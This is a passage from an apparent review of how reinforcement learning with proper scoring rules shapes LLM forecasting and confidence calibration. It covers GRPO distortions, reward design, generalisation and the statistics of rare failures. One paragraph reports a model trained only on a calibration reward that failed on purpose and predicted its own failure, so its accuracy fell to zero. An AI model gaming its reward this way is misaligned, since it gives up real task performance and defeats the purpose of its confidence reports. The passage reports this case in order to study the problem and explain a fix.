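Under any proper score, forecasters do best on average by reporting their true beliefs, but training with different proper scores may not produce equally good forecasters. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B on the same 7,076 questions, each with a different proper score. On 965 other questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.186 and a calibration error of 0.110. A flat forecaster, which gives every question the same probability, would have had a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the logarithmic score reduced calibration error the most, to 0.043, and reduced the Brier score to 0.165. Training with a score that mainly penalises errors near 50% reduced calibration error only to 0.095. The main comparison had one training run per score, so small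 differences between the copies could be due to chance.

In the experiment, the program treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so the reward gave the model no incentive to distinguish a 1-in-1,000 risk from a 1-in-a-million one.

In those two experiments the model received its news in the prompt. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to search for evidence itself and to forecast each event on several dates before the outcome. Training on 1,028 events lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (The score runs from 0 to 2 because it adds up the errors on all possible answers, and a question can have more than two.) Training on only one date per event lowered the score on the first benchmark less, to 0.668.

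To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues swapped the articles that the trained and untrained versions had collected. Given the same articles, the trained version's forecasts were better by about 0.06. The articles it had found improved the forecasts of every model that read them, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from getting better at turning evidence into probabilities.

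### How training can push small risks to zero

A proper score doesn't guarantee honest forecasts if the training method distorts it. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues found that one version of their model gave a probability of exactly 0 to events that were merely unlikely. That version was trained with GRPO, a common method that compares each forecast's reward with the average reward for the same question and divides the difference by the standard deviation of those rewards.

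A short calculation shows what the division does. Suppose an event has a true probability q, and the model's forecasts for it cluster around p with a small standard deviation s. Raising a forecast slightly improves the Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − p) if the event happens and worsens it at a rate of 2p if it doesn't. The standard deviation of the rewards is about 2(1 − p)s if the event happens and 2ps if it doesn't. Dividing by it cancels the factors that depend on p, and the average push on the forecast becomes

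q / s − (1 − q) / s = (2q − 1) / s.

This is negative whenever q is below one half, however low the forecast already is. Training would keep lowering the forecast for a 1-in-200 risk, or even a 40% risk, until it reached zero. In effect, the division replaces the Brier score with the absolute-distance score from the opening section, which rewards reporting small risks as zero.

Ye and colleagues prove a more general version for questions with several answers, where the distortion can also go in other directions. They remedy it by leaving out the division, which improved the probabilities and kept the share of correct top answers about the same. In the 2025 experiment, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell from 39% to 8%.

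### Training a model to predict its own success

An agent's estimate of its own success needs a different reward, because the agent can affect the outcome. If the reward depends only on how accurate the estimate is, an agent can get a perfect score by failing on purpose and predicting failure. This happened in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), where a model trained with the Brier score as its only reward fell from 45% accuracy to zero, while its calibration error fell to 0.005.

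Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this by adding 1 point for a correct answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c, the expected reward is

p − [(p − c)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (p − c)².

The best confidence is still c = p, and the reward is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be correct always gets a higher reward. Damani and colleagues used this reward to train a small model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a version trained only to be correct, and the two were about equally accurate.

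*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained a small agent to state its chance of eventual success at every step of a long household task in a text game. The calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward. Most of this improvement came from learning that success is rare. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, so answering 5.7% every time would give almost no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

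Training also raised the share of the agents' most confident early steps that belonged to successful attempts, from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents had mainly learned to recognise which tasks they would fail. In this game they got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task, which an agent must be able to do to stop an attempt partway through. In a second game, agents got somewhat better at this early in their attempts.

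### Corrections on new kinds of question

All these methods learn from one set of questions, but users will ask about other things. Dai and colleagues tested several corrections on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, which their training data didn't include. The table gives the results for the open model Qwen3-32B. The last row shows a version of the model that another group had trained on resolved outcomes.

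| Correction | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.238 | 0.097 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.251 | 0.148 |
| Beta-Bernoulli calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 |
| Training on outcomes | 0.258 | 0.159 |

Logistic recalibration and training on outcomes both improved forecasts on Metaculus and Polymarket questions but made them worse on Kalshi questions. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator still helped on Kalshi, perhaps because it takes the question as input. However, a smaller Qwen model that a different group had trained on outcomes did improve on Kalshi.

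Results for stated confidence are mixed too. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.21 on six other sets of questions, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model. This was still seven times the trained model's error on familiar questions. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training with the Brier score on trivia questions made the model better at ranking its mathematics answers by how likely they were to be right, but its calibration error on them was 33%, about the same as the 32% before training. Training the model on a different target, based on how much its sampled answers varied, reduced the error to 3%. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) reports that confidence training on trivia carried over to commonsense and medical questions.

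It isn't clear whether training a model on outcomes is better than correcting its forecasts afterwards. On Dai and colleagues' original test questions, Qwen3-32B's forecasts had the same Brier score (0.137) after a simple statistical correction as those of the version trained on outcomes. But the correction and the training used different data. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls for a comparison with the same data, model and computing budget.

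### How many trials it takes to rule out a rare failure

If an action fails with probability p, the probability that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with n straight successes at the 95% level.

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed in a row |
|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 |
| Above 1% | 299 |
| Above 1 in 501 (the contract's threshold) | about 1,500 |
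| Above 0.1% | about 3,000 |

An action with a true failure rate of 0.5% is safe enough, but it has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials and so failing this test. With one failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 470 trials in total.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and the failure rate stays the same. Three hundred loans made during one boom are weak evidence of the default rate in a recession. A firm that signs ten contracts a month would need two and a half years to sign 300. By then it would probably be using a different model, and that model's errors might need a different correction.

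### Results that nobody sees

A firm observes the results only of the actions it takes, so ordinary experience leaves many overestimates of risk in place and corrects underestimates at great cost. If the model wrongly puts the risk of a safe contract at 5%, the firm doesn't sign and never finds out that the estimate was too high. If the model overlooks the clause, the firm signs and eventually learns of the mistake by losing $5 million.

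The record of chosen actions is also a biased sample of the model's estimates because of the optimizer's curse. A correction fitted to that record will make the model look too optimistic even if its estimates are unbiased across all the options. Occasionally choosing at random among low-stakes options would give a fairer sample and reveal some of the overestimates.

Collecting data this way makes no sense for the largest losses. In the contract example, 300 signings would cost the firm $4.5 million on average and would most likely produce only one or two penalties, too few to estimate the rate well.

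### Substitutes for risking the loss

Staged trials limit the harm from each failure. A company can send a software update to 1% of its users first, and the firm could negotiate a penalty of $50,000 for its first 300 contracts. At the original 1-in-200 risk, each of those contracts would be worth $9,700 on average, so the firm could expect to profit from the trial. But lowering the stakes may also change the probability of failure. The other party might enforce a $5 million clause more eagerly than a $50,000 one, and an update that works for 1% of users can still fail under the full load.

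Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide data sooner. Suppose the penalty clause takes effect when a delivery is 30 days late. In 200 contracts, 10 deliveries (5%) are more than 10 days late, and none reaches 30. With only ten near misses and no penalties, we can say with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of near misses lead to a penalty. Multiplying this by the near-miss rate of about 5% gives an upper limit of about 1.3% on the chance of a penalty per contract, hardly better than the 1.5% from counting 200 contracts without a penalty. Near misses help much more if other evidence, such as a carrier's delivery records, shows how often a 10-day delay becomes a 30-day one.

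Historical base rates are easy to try and often hard to beat. In one FreeCiv test, the average from seven other games was more accurate than every language model, and LEAP's calibration depended on its starting estimate. But it can be hard to find past cases that are similar enough. A firm that lets an AI agent sign contracts for the first time can look up how often a particular type of clause takes effect, but not how often this agent will miss one.

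Simulators can produce thousands of disasters without risk. A developer could train a model on replays of Micropolis, where the true probability of a meltdown is available, and correct its estimates of rare events far faster than real accidents would allow. No published study seems to have tested whether this would improve estimates of real risks. The Kalshi results are a reason for caution, because two corrections failed to carry over even from some prediction markets to another.
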